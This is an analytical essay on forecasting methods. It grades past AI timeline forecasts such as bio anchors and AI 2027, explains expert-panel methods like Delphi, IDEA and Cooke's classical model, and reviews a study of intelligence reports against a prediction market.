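His largest error was about propaganda. He expected AI-driven persuasion and censorship to grow so much that by 2026 American liberals and conservatives would be using separate sets of technology. He told Collier that he had extended a trend from 2021, when many technology companies seemed to be moderating political speech in favour of the left. The companies then moderated less, and some changed sides. He is still unsure how much hidden persuasion takes place, but accepts that he was probably wrong.

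He also expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024 as new factories opened, but the factories were late and the shortage got worse. Some of his other predictions were too conservative. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots in 2026, and the real number is above a billion.

He correctly predicted that companies would produce AI agents, but he expected them to do it by training language models to play games such as *Diplomacy*. They actually trained them on mathematics, coding and web research. He also imagined assistants that played video games with their users. He says he should have roughly estimated the cost, because processing the images is expensive and would bring in little revenue.

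The grader felt that the technical predictions were more accurate than those about society, and Collier's review fits that impression. If the impression is right, it is some evidence that working out the mechanism helps more with technical questions than with social ones. An analyst can think through what a text predictor makes possible, but has much less to go on when predicting which political side technology executives will take.

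The scores are rough judgments. The grader spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after showing them to Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo had predicted that developers would release no substantially bigger models in 2024. The grader listed this among the most impressive predictions, but Collier counted it as a miss because some companies did train bigger models. The grader also rejected a prediction that excitement about AI would begin to fade in 2024, which a commenter thought was exactly right.

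### Biological Anchors

Ajeya Cotra's report on "biological anchors", which she wrote at Open Philanthropy in 2020, is much closer to the usual idea of a deep investigation. It forecasts when developers could afford to train artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can do the mental work people do. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains the calculation, which goes as follows:

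1. Take the amount of computation behind the most advanced AI of 2020. GPT-3 needed about 10²³ arithmetic operations.
2. Estimate how much computation it would take to train AGI. Cotra used several guesses from biology, or anchors. Some started from the human brain and varied in how far ahead the AI would have to plan, from seconds to years. Another used all the computation in animals' brains over the whole of evolution. She gave each anchor a weight and combined them.
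3. Forecast the growth of *effective compute*, which is the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently developers use it. It grows as companies spend more, as chips get cheaper and as researchers find better algorithms.
4. Find the year in which the available effective compute reaches the amount required.

The median date was in the early 2050s. By 2026 that looked about twenty years too late.

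Cotra was right about much of what people had found strange. AI did improve mainly because companies built giant data centres, and she came close on both their spending and the price of computation. Her combined anchor still looks reasonable, because keeping only the most plausible anchor, a human brain that plans hours to days ahead, hardly changes the result.

The main error was in algorithmic progress. Cotra's model assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200%. A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that effective compute has to grow by a factor of 10¹², which is roughly what the model required.

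| Assumption | Computation, growth per year | Algorithms, growth per year | Combined | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.8× | 1.3× | 3.6× | 22 |
| Corrected for algorithms only | 2.8× | 3.0× | 8.3× | 13 |
| Corrected for both | 3.6× | 3.0× | 10.7× | 12 |

Correcting the one input removes nine of the ten excess years. (Cotra's own date is later than the first row implies, partly because her model assumed slower growth in later decades.) Astral Codex Ten describes a similar test on the full model. Tom Davidson updated the model in 2023 to allow for AI that speeds up AI research, which moved the median to 2043. When John Crox put measured growth rates into Davidson's version in 2025, it gave 2030.

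An error in a growth rate affects a forecast more than an error in the starting guess, or anchor, because it compounds every year. At the original rate of 3.6× a year, an anchor that was wrong by a factor of 100 would have moved the date by less than four years. Many critics still attacked the anchors, which were easier to criticize. For example, most of the animal brains in the evolutionary anchor belonged to nematode worms.

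Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of image-recognition software, which found that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She then lowered the figure, reasoning that researchers had been working directly on that benchmark and that nobody could yet work so directly on AGI. Progress turned out to be faster on hard tasks, where there is more left to improve. On a logarithmic scale, about 30% of the error in her estimate came from her adjustment and the rest from the study.

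She also wrote that, of the model's four main parts, she had spent the least time on this one. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed this out at the time and complained that she had "spent time on the wrong things". A long investigation reduces error only in the parts that the analyst investigates, and the headline of this 169-page report depended heavily on one person's quick forecast, with nobody else's estimate to average it against.

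Her stated uncertainty was also too narrow. The model gave less than a 10% chance of AGI by the dates that forecasters now consider most likely. Two years later, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research argued that the uncertainty was too narrow because the model used single values for algorithmic progress and the price of computation instead of ranges. With ranges, a standard check of which inputs matter most would probably have shown that algorithmic progress was among them.

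Some critics think the problem went beyond one input. They argue that an institution can commission a long report, with equations and graphs, from someone who will sincerely reach a conclusion that doesn't shock anyone. On this reading, the 2050s seemed like a respectable answer in 2020, and the calculation was fitted to it.

This suspicion is plausible, since Cotra's adjustment, which was a matter of judgment, and the smaller errors in the model all made the date later. But she gave reasons for the adjustment and invited readers to change it, and three independent errors will all point in the same direction one time in four. One report isn't enough to confirm the suspicion. To test it, someone would have to collect many commissioned reports and check whether their authors' discretionary choices usually moved the answer towards the accepted view.

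Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, objected to the method itself. He expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant, and so expected AGI sooner. Astral Codex Ten judges that he was right about the date but that no such approach has appeared. Others reply that he had in mind the models of 2024 and later, which improve by reasoning longer before answering.

### *AI 2027*

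*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, applies the method of Kokotajlo's 2021 essay on a larger scale. It had several authors, so it tests the work of a small team. The story ends with superhuman AI before the end of 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says of the story's detail that vague claims are more likely to come true, but specific ones give people a definite hypothesis to consider.

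In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 by calculating how fast each measurable quantity had moved compared with the scenario. On average, those quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. The 65% is an average over categories, which the authors preferred to the average over individual predictions. The latter was higher, at 75%, because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule.

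Progress reached only 65% of the predicted pace, but anyone who believed the authors' median forecasts would have expected it to lag, because the scenario was faster than those medians by the time it came out. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that they considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the co-authors, reports that Kokotajlo's own median moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project, and suggests reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. The predictions for 2025 were also easy in one respect, since the authors made them less than nine months before the year ended.

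The gradings then changed quickly. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put the pace at 70–90% in August. They counted the section on China as a miss because the Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects as the scenario described. The biggest error was in predicting public attention to AI, though they wondered whether they had chosen a bad measure. Revenue was ahead of the scenario. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that the scenario's figure for the largest AI company was $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

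In November, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and that AI caused most of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that this puts the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the forecast in *AI 2027*. They now expect AI that outperforms the best human researchers in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development.

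The same estimate counts against their newer mathematical model. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had put the probability of a speed-up this large by November below 4%. If METR is right, that forecast gets a Brier score of at least 0.92, close to the worst possible. METR's range was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate of progress, so the true speed-up could be smaller and the forecast less wrong. But on this point, a story its authors had called unusually fast was closer to reality than a model they had spent much longer refining.

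FutureSearch (2026), the outside firm that made forecasts for the project, has also looked back at the scenario. It had predicted slower progress because of research bottlenecks, companies' commercial incentives and government intervention. Its forecasters had found the scenario far-fetched, but a year later they thought many of its specific predictions were "scarily close" to reality. They also point out that three of the scenario's authors moved towards the firm's slower view during 2025, before Kokotajlo and Lifland moved back in early 2026. A reviewer would have judged the report less favourably at the end of 2025 than in November 2026.

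### *Situational Awareness*

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay from June 2024, predicted AGI by 2027, trillion-dollar computing clusters and an AI arms race between the United States and China. In March 2026 an evaluator had Claude compare the essay's main claims with the available evidence and had Google's Gemini criticise the results. The clearest miss in the evaluation was revenue, which Aschenbrenner had predicted would reach $100 billion a year by mid-2026, when the best figure at the time of the evaluation was $60 billion.

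Commenters objected that an error of less than a factor of two, with months still to go, was not bad. Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion by July. The prediction was almost exactly right if it was about the industry, but still too high if it was about a single company.

*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), a later grading, identifies a different prediction as the clearest miss, that freely available models would fade. Chinese companies have in fact kept theirs within months of the best. The scorecard rates three other major predictions as on track, two as open and two as too early to grade. The central prediction, AGI by 2027, had not yet come due.

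Commenters on the March evaluation also complained that it had barely covered the arms race, which they considered the core of the essay, and the evaluator added a section on it. Some saw little sign of a race, since China was spending far less on AI than the United States. Others thought China's progress partly supported Aschenbrenner. So a tally that weights eight predictions equally may be misleading when the essay's argument depends on two or three of them.

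### Did the extra work remove the shared error?

The best argument for deep reports was that months of work could correct an error that quick forecasters share. In AI, crowds repeatedly expected progress to be slower than it was. Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner largely avoided this error, but Cotra did not, even though she had identified the main cause of progress and measured most of it well.

Todd compares the two formats using his own forecasts. In March 2025 he published a long article arguing that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and a few months later he joined the expert panel described earlier and made what he calls rushed forecasts. He now judges that about three of the article's projections were on track and three or four were too slow. Of his panel forecasts, three were within his stated range and two were much too slow.

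He explains many of the errors the same way. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he didn't know whether that would last, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the older trend and the newer one. Even with weeks of research, he couldn't settle which trend to extend, and the compromise made his numbers too low in both formats. Kokotajlo may have done better because he committed to a view of what was driving progress. But an analyst who commits to the wrong view will do worse than one who compromises, which is why Tetlock's hedgehogs did so badly.

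### Which reports get remembered

Kokotajlo's 2021 essay is famous largely because so much of it came true. Suppose 200 people had each published a scenario with ten bold, unrelated predictions, each with a 30% chance of being right. By luck alone, about two of them would get seven or more right, and their scenarios would be the ones people still read five years later.

This problem is smaller for the other three reports, because they became influential before anyone could check their predictions. Cotra's report is still famous even though its date looks wrong. *AI 2027* is also its lead author's second attempt, and a forecaster's next prediction is a fairer test than the one that made them well known.

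But all four are about the speed of AI progress, and progress was fast. Todd finds that over 18 months nearly everyone except the heads of AI companies expected too little progress. Anyone inclined to expect fast progress would therefore have done well on dozens of predictions. If AI had stalled in 2023, people would now be grading the sceptics' essays instead of these reports. Kokotajlo names Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as someone who expected AGI too early, and few people go back to grade forecasts like that. The four reports are much closer to one test than four, because they are about one trend and the same person led two of them.

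The graders were rarely neutral either. The *AI 2027* team graded its own work and dropped some older predictions in August 2026. Dropping them makes sense for tracking the current pace but makes the record harder to use. The team has been open about its methods, and critics have questioned the details. In a discussion at Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that an 80% score combined companies' revenue with their valuation. Valuation had been moving at 44% of the predicted pace a few months earlier and had since caught up. FutureSearch's praise is more credible than most because its forecasters had predicted slower progress, though they too had worked on the project.

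Most of these reports also lack probabilities, so we can't tell whether a given number of correct predictions is good. Kokotajlo got 19 of 35 predictions fully right. If he gave each an even chance, he did slightly better than he expected, but if he was 90% sure of each, he was badly overconfident. He says he never meant that every detail would happen, which suggests the lower figure, but readers have to guess. Cotra's report and the recent updates to *AI 2027* do give probabilities, so we can tell how unlikely the actual outcomes were under their models.

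The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, gives a more complete record. It ends with about ten predictions for the next year and grades for the previous set, so readers can see all the misses. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 (48%) were right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. That rate isn't comparable with Kokotajlo's 54%, because the writers grade themselves and look only a year ahead.

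A fair sample of deep reports would have to start with a list made before the outcomes were known, such as every long forecast that a group of institutions finished in a given year, including any they decided not to publish. People who don't know the outcomes would extract the predictions, because readers disagree about what a text predicts. When the grader of Kokotajlo's essay had an AI model extract its predictions, the model found two valid ones that the grader had overlooked but missed several others. Where the author gave no probability, several readers would independently assign one. Graders with no stake in the result would then apply rules fixed in advance, and a crowd would have answered the same questions on the same date. The reports would also have to cover many unrelated subjects, so that one surprise couldn't decide the comparison.

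Intelligence agencies already have part of what this requires, since they keep their failed estimates in the same archives as their successes, but scoring those estimates is still difficult. *On the Accuracy*, an essay from the CIA's professional journal, gives the hypothetical example of an estimate that the Soviets will have 500 missiles of some type, when they turn out to have 510. Most people would call that correct, but nobody had decided in advance how many more missiles would make it wrong.

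## The case for structured expert panels

Advocates of structured panels agree with defenders of deep reports that a new question takes real knowledge of the subject, and with defenders of crowds that relying on one person is a mistake. So they bring several experts together and control how the experts influence one another. The experts first answer alone, which keeps their errors independent, then see the others' answers and reasons and revise their own.

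Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, argue that judging an uncertain event requires knowing the subject, adapting that knowledge to new circumstances, and putting its limits into numbers. An eminent scientist may have only the first of these abilities, and a good procedure is meant to help with the other two.

Gardner and Tetlock's claim that extra knowledge soon stops improving forecasts was about politics and economics, and technical subjects may be different. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment at a technical training institution in which teachers answered technical questions with narrower ranges and better calibration than students.

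### Delphi

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the *Delphi* method and first used it for forecasts of automation, space travel and weapons up to 30 years ahead. It works as follows:

1. A facilitator sends every expert the same questionnaire, and they answer it privately.
2. The facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers without names, ideally with the reasons behind them.
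3. The experts answer again, changing whatever they like.
4. The facilitator repeats this for a few rounds and then reports the group's answer.

Anonymity lets a junior researcher disagree with a famous professor without repercussions. But the experts never talk to each other, so much depends on the facilitator, as OTexts' *The Delphi method* points out. Two experts may interpret a question differently and never realize it.

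### IDEA

The *IDEA* protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) keeps Delphi's private answers but adds a conversation. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, describe the steps:

1. *Investigate.* Each expert researches the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest and a best estimate. For a quantity, they also say how confident they are that the truth lies in that range.
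2. *Discuss.* The facilitator shows the group everyone's answers. The experts compare evidence, question each other's reasoning and sort out what the question means.
3. *Estimate.* Each expert gives a second answer, privately and anonymously.
4. *Aggregate.* The facilitator combines the second answers mathematically, often with a plain average.

Delphi's inventors wanted the experts to reach a consensus, although many later users don't. IDEA's designers advise against seeking one, because people may agree just to end an argument.

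### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke's *classical model* gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions from their own field. The organiser knows the answers or soon will, but the experts don't. In a study of food poisoning for the US Centers for Disease Control, one test question asked how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200. Experts give three values for each question: a low value that they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high value that they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

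These values divide the scale into four intervals. Over many questions, the true answers should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The *calibration score* measures how closely an expert's record fits that pattern. If *N* is the number of questions, *pₖ* the share of answers that should fall into interval *k* and *sₖ* the share that did, the organiser calculates:

**2*N* × Σ *sₖ* ln(*sₖ*/*pₖ*)**

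The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by chance, calculated from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near zero means the expert's stated uncertainty is probably wrong.

Experts could do well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the *information score* rewards narrow ones. For each question, the organiser takes a scale slightly wider than the span of all the experts' answers and calculates Σ *pₖ* ln(*pₖ*/*rₖ*), where *pₖ* is the probability the expert assigns to interval *k* and *rₖ* is the share of the scale that interval covers. The score is the average over all questions.

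An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information, but anyone whose calibration falls below a cut-off gets no weight. The organiser picks the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the test questions.

Suppose three experts, A, B and C, answer ten test questions and always put their median in the middle of the scale. A's 90% ranges cover half of the scale, B's cover a fifth and C's cover a tenth.

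| Expert | True answers in each interval | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 36% |
| B | 1, 4, 3, 2 | 0.31 | 1.15 | 0.36 | 64% |
| C | 2, 3, 2, 3 | 0.014 | 1.76 | 0.02 | 0% |

Five of the ten answers fell outside C's ranges, when only one should have. C gets no weight in the table, on the assumption that the combined forecast scores best without C. Otherwise C's weight would be 4%. C's information score is nearly five times A's, but that doesn't make up for a calibration score about one-fortieth of A's.

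The organiser then applies the weights to the question of interest. If A gives a 10% chance that the sea will rise by more than a metre, B 4% and C 0.1%, the weighted forecast is 6.2%, compared with 4.7% for a plain average.

### How accurate panels have been

*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed the experiments on Delphi. In 12 studies, Delphi did better than a statistical average of judgments from people who had not interacted. It did worse in two and tied in two. It did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one, again with two ties. It had no consistent advantage over other structured procedures.

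The 12–2 result matters most here because it suggests that feedback adds something to averaging. But a count of wins doesn't show how large the gain is. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique* adds that there were few such studies and that many left out important conditions, so it is hard to know which part of the method helps. Hanea and colleagues warn that answers can converge over the rounds without becoming more accurate. They also report that feedback seems to work better when it includes people's reasons.

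Hemming and colleagues tested IDEA on the Great Barrier Reef, where monitoring data would soon settle the questions. They randomly assigned 76 people to eight groups and asked about 14 quantities, such as water temperature and the density of coral-eating starfish, 13 of which could be scored. The typical individual's initial error score was 0.042. Averaging within the groups reduced it to about 0.032, and after discussion the groups' typical score was 0.027, so about two-thirds of the improvement came from averaging. A combined group of all 58 people who finished did no better than a typical group of five to nine.

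The groups' 80% ranges contained the truth 69% of the time before discussion and 77% afterwards, a difference of one of the 13 questions. Some of the benefit came from catching simple mistakes. During the discussion, one participant corrected an estimate of 60 starfish per two-minute survey to 0.6, much closer to the true figure of 0.14.

Hanea and colleagues used IDEA in the forecasting tournament that the Good Judgment Project won. About 150 people took part over four years, in groups of around ten. Most of those who changed their forecasts moved towards what eventually happened. People who commented more and shared more sources also scored better, though they may have been more diligent to begin with.

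Neither IDEA study had a control group that answered twice without discussion, so second thoughts alone might explain the improvement.

Cooke's method has the largest body of data, but it is rarely tested directly, because organisers call in experts when nobody can measure the quantity of interest and so seldom learn the true answer. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), Colson and Cooke therefore used the test questions from 33 studies. They used 80% of each study's questions to weight the experts and the other 20% to score the combined forecast, and averaged the results over every possible split. The weighted forecast beat the equally weighted one in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about one time in a thousand if weighting made no difference.

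"Beat" here means scored higher on calibration multiplied by information, the same product that sets the weights. On the questions held back, the weighted forecasts had about twice the information of the equally weighted ones but were slightly less well calibrated. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, found the same pattern in 49 studies. Weighting beat equal weights in 42 of them, but its average calibration score was lower, at 0.43 against 0.54. Anyone who mainly wants to avoid being surprised might reasonably prefer equal weights.

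Cooke and colleagues also compared single best estimates. Averaging the experts' medians, the usual practice, produced errors 1.65 times as large as those from the median of the weighted forecast and 1.46 times as large as those from the median of the *equally* weighted forecast. Most of the gain therefore came from asking for ranges and combining whole distributions. In the salmonella example, the 48 experts' medians averaged 533, while the medians of both combined distributions were close to the true value of 200.

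Critics doubt that a handful of test questions can rank experts. According to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), Bolger and Rowe calculated that it would take 1,546 judgments to detect a difference of 0.1 in calibration. In the three-expert example, B's calibration score would have risen from 0.31 to 0.83, and B's weight from 64% to 82%, if just one of the two answers above B's range had fallen just inside it.

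Cooke and colleagues reply with a test in which they randomly reassigned each panel's answers among its members a thousand times, creating imaginary experts who differ only by luck. If luck explained the real differences, the real panel's average calibration should have beaten 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20, so some experts are better than others at judging their own uncertainty. Ten questions are enough to expose someone like C, but too few to choose between A and B.

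### Loud voices and self-selected experts

One objection to discussion is that a confident person who is wrong may persuade the rest. In the earlier formula, this would reduce the spread of the answers but increase the group's shared bias, so the panel would look more certain as it became less accurate.

The private second answer is meant to prevent this, and in these studies it seems to have worked. Hanea and colleagues report that participants' forecasts were about as correlated after discussion as before. On the reef questions, the typical participant changed only three of 13 best estimates. Hemming and colleagues saw little sign of groupthink and thought people were, if anything, too attached to their first answers. But participants had little reason to defer to anyone, and Hanea and colleagues say it is unclear whether the results would hold where people compete for status or guard information,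 as they may in a government agency.

Stubbornness also limits how much a panel can learn from a member who is right. Suppose nine analysts in September 1962 had put the chance of Soviet missiles in Cuba at 10%, and John McCone had put it at 60%. Under IDEA, everyone would have heard his argument about the anti-aircraft weapons. But if he had persuaded nobody, the panel's average would have been 15%. On long-run risks, extended discussion has sometimes failed to narrow panelists' disagreements at all.

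A second objection is that the specialists on a panel may share a bias from the start, because someone who thinks a catastrophe is impossible is unlikely to spend a career studying it. Asking experts to nominate other experts can make this worse. In the reef study, participants nominated men as experts more than twice as often as they nominated women, although the men who took part were on average less accurate and more overconfident. None of the best performers had joined through a recommendation.

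Advocates reply that organisers should recruit more widely. IDEA's designers would admit anyone who knows enough to understand the questions, and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel both included superforecasters alongside specialists. In the reef study, neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy, so organisers might lose little accuracy by inviting outsiders.

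This reply is awkward for people who began by arguing that knowledge matters. Most of the reef participants had some training in ecology, so the two claims are compatible if basic understanding helps a lot and seniority adds little. But that is close to what Gardner and Tetlock say about politics. Recruiting outsiders also only shows that two groups disagree, not which of them is biased.

### Test questions for something that has never happened

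Cooke's method uses test questions, which can show whose judgment to trust. It can help with an unprecedented question only if good test questions exist for it.

Cooke and colleagues suggest treating the question of interest as a measurement that someone could make in principle. Describing that measurement precisely often brings to mind similar ones that people have made but not published. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, the organisers spent more time agreeing on the best test questions than coming up with them.

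No country had left the European Union before Britain, but food prices had a long history. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) tested its experts with questions about past price changes, then asked them how far prices would move under each scenario. Such test questions can identify an expert who underestimates how much food prices vary, but they are much less useful for finding out who understands the unprecedented part, which was the effect of new border checks on the supply of fresh vegetables.

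Whether a good test score carries over to a new question depends on what it measures. If it measures a general habit, such as giving ranges that are wide enough, it may well carry over. The shuffling test gives some support for this, because the differences between experts persisted from one question to the next. But those questions came from a single field and usually a single session. Cooke and colleagues concede that if the differences came from something particular to the test questions, the results might not extend to the questions of interest. If the score mostly measures knowledge, as the comparison of teachers and students suggests, it should carry over only where the same knowledge applies.

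The answers to test questions may also share a common cause, so one surprise can make an expert fail many of them, as Calleo (2026) points out in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*. In simulations, the standard test rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. Calleo's baseline estimates suggest that the 18 to 21 test questions in three real studies were worth only 11 to 13 independent ones. If the correlation between every pair of questions is at least 0.25, no number of questions is worth more than about 15 independent ones.

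The organiser of a panel on whether AI will cause a catastrophe could test the members on next year's benchmark scores, chip sales and company revenues. The speed of AI progress would affect nearly all the answers, as with the predictions in the deep reports, so a good score would be little evidence that a member understands whether an advanced system would resist its developers.

Weighting could even make such a forecast worse. The information score favours narrow ranges, which an expert can safely give about a stable past. In the worked example, B earned 64% of the weight largely by giving narrow ranges. If B's ranges stay as narrow when conditions change, the combined forecast will be overconfident about the question the organiser convened the panel to answer. Weighted forecasts already lose some calibration on held-back questions of the same kind, and the loss could easily be larger on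 a new kind.

The ideal test would be to have experts predict another past unprecedented event using only what people knew beforehand. But experts already know how the famous cases turned out, and the obscure ones are likely to fall outside their field.

An organiser can write good test questions for parts of an unprecedented question, such as how much prices normally vary, and for whether experts admit uncertainty. The answers can't show who has the right theory of how the new event would come about, but they can reveal badly overconfident experts, who are common. According to *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, only 140 of 530 experts had a calibration score above 0.05. Beyond this screening, it would be safer to publish the equally weighted forecast next to the one weighted by test scores, and to examine the favoured experts' arguments if the two differ greatly.

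Delphi and IDEA don't need test questions, so organisers can use them on any subject. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, for example, used IDEA to identify emerging issues in biotechnology. But the evidence that discussion improves IDEA forecasts comes from questions that resolved within about a year. Participants could often look up recent data, and a mistaken estimate stood out because other people knew roughly what the number should be. When nobody knows the rough answer, a panel can still catch a misread question, but it has much less evidence for deciding whose argument is right.

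## Intelligence reports against a prediction market

Few researchers have compared written reports with a crowd's forecasts on the same questions. Intelligence agencies are the obvious place to do it, because they produce forecasts all year round and most of those forecasts can soon be checked against events. But Friedman and Zeckhauser complain in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that the US agencies do not systematically score their own estimates.

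In 2010 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, opened a *prediction market* on the government's classified network. Traders in such a market buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents for a contract that pays a dollar suggests a probability of about 60%. This market used points instead of money. It collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people before its funding ran out in 2020, according to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022).

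### Ninety-nine forecasts from 41 reports

In 2018 Stastny and Lehner published the closest thing to a direct test of a crowd against written reports. They used 41 classified reports from October 2012 to May 2014, covering more than 30 parts of the world. Each report analyzed the forces driving events and gave forecasts in words.

The researchers could not reveal the real forecasts, so they made up a typical one. In it, analysts have "moderate confidence" that a country faces a higher risk of widespread violence, and cannot rule out that one group will confront another's militia. A market question has to be more exact, such as whether clashes between the two groups will kill at least 100 people in a single week before 1 January 2014, with at least ten dead on each side. Of the 99 questions in the final analysis, 71 were this precise and 28 kept looser wording.

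Traders then priced the questions on the market. Meanwhile five experienced analysts who had no part in the reports read them and gave four probabilities for each question they covered, in this order:

1. Their own forecast before reading the report.
2. The probability they took from the report, setting aside their own opinion. This is the imputed probability.
3. The probability the report would support in the light of events since its publication.
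4. Their own forecast after reading.

Stastny and Lehner compared the probabilities that readers imputed to the reports with the market price on the day each reader answered. Their main measure was absolute error, the gap between the probability and the outcome, which averaged 0.302 for the market and 0.416 for the reports. The market was closer on 69 of the 99 questions, and its lead was about the same on precise and loose wordings.

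The market was also better calibrated, though neither method did well.

| Stated probability | Reports: questions | Reports: events that happened | Market: questions | Market: events that happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 19 | 4 | 33 | 1 |
| 20–40% | 29 | 1 | 35 | 4 |
| 40–60% | 22 | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| 60–80% | 24 | 8 | 15 | 4 |
| 80–100% | 5 | 3 | 6 | 6 |

Only 18 of the 99 events happened, but the average probability was about 35% on the market and 43% in the reports, so both made change look much more likely than it was. Answering 0% every time would have given an absolute error of 0.18, lower than either. This is partly a flaw in absolute error, which rewards forecasters for rounding any unlikely event down to zero.

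The Brier score does not have this flaw. A rough calculation from the table gives about 0.14 for the market and 0.22 for the reports. A forecaster who knew that 18% of these events would happen, and gave that number every time, would have scored 0.15. The market therefore did only slightly better than this base rate, which nobody knew at the time, and the reports did clearly worse.

### Did the market have newer information?

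The market had an unfair advantage because its prices changed every day, while the reports were not updated. A report's questions were posted 13 to 237 days after it was published, and traders could use anything they learned in between.

The market's lead shrank as the delay grew, the opposite of what we would expect if fresh news explained the lead. The market's average advantage in absolute error was 0.170 for questions posted within 35 days, 0.117 for delays of 36 to 50 days, and 0.017 for longer delays. This is helpful but not conclusive, since the delays were not random. The reports with the longest delays may have covered slower-moving subjects, where news mattered less.

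The third probability from each reader gives a better check, because it let the readers bring the report up to date. This reduced the error from 0.416 to 0.394, closing about a fifth of the gap. Five readers could not know everything the traders collectively knew, so news may account for somewhat more than a fifth of the gap, but it is unlikely to account for most of it.

### Whose forecasts were they?

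David Mandel, a Canadian defence scientist, disputed the main conclusion in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is…* (2019). He doubts that anyone can state a personal forecast, read a long report on the same subject and then disregard the forecast. Judges fail at a similar task when they try to ignore inadmissible evidence. In the trial's data, readers' own probabilities correlated at 0.52 with those they imputed to the reports. Readers who were better forecasters also imputed more accurate forecasts to the reports.

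Mandel then scored all the forecasts, counting each reader's answer separately.

| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own, before the report | 0.194 |
| Imputed from the report | 0.252 |
| Imputed, with later events | 0.238 |
| Readers' own, after the report | 0.150 |

The second row most weakens the case for crowds. Five people working alone, with nobody averaging their answers, were about as accurate as a market with thousands of members. After reading the reports, they scored better than the market, although that difference could easily be luck (p = 0.087). Their individual scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362, so a different five might have made the reports look much better or worse.

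The imputed probabilities scored about the same as answering 50% to everything. Mandel doubts that the government's chosen specialists were that much worse than colleagues who knew less about the subject. He thinks it more likely that the readers lost information when they turned prose into numbers.

Readers disagreed enough about the reports that misreadings could explain the reports' worse score. At least two readers imputed a probability on 83 questions, and on 22 of those, two readers were 50 percentage points or more apart. If a reader's number differs from the intended one by a random amount with a standard deviation of *s*, the expected Brier score rises by *s*². The reports scored 0.064 worse than the market in Mandel's table, so random misreadings of about 25 points would be enough to produce the whole difference. Misreadings of that size should put two readers at least 50 points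 apart on about 23 of the 83 questions, close to the 22 observed.

However, misreadings that cancel out across questions leave the average *absolute* error unchanged, and the reports were worse on that measure too. So either the analysts forecast less accurately than the market, or the readers' mistakes were mostly in one direction. For example, an analyst may write "we cannot rule out" about an event with a 5% chance, and a reader who takes the phrase to mean 30% will overstate the danger of many things that never happen.

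### The answer to Mandel

Lehner and Stastny replied in 2019 that a high correlation proves little. Suppose someone guesses next year's monthly temperatures in Toronto and then copies the forecasts from a weather website. The two lists will be highly correlated because summer is warmer than winter, even though the guesses had no influence on the forecasts copied.

They proposed comparing each reader's imputed probabilities with *other* readers' personal forecasts, since neither could have influenced the other. The correlation averaged 0.26, compared with 0.43 when both numbers came from the same reader. The difference between the squared correlations suggests that readers' own opinions explain about 12% of the variation in the imputed probabilities. This answers Mandel's first charge well, though a modest bias remains.

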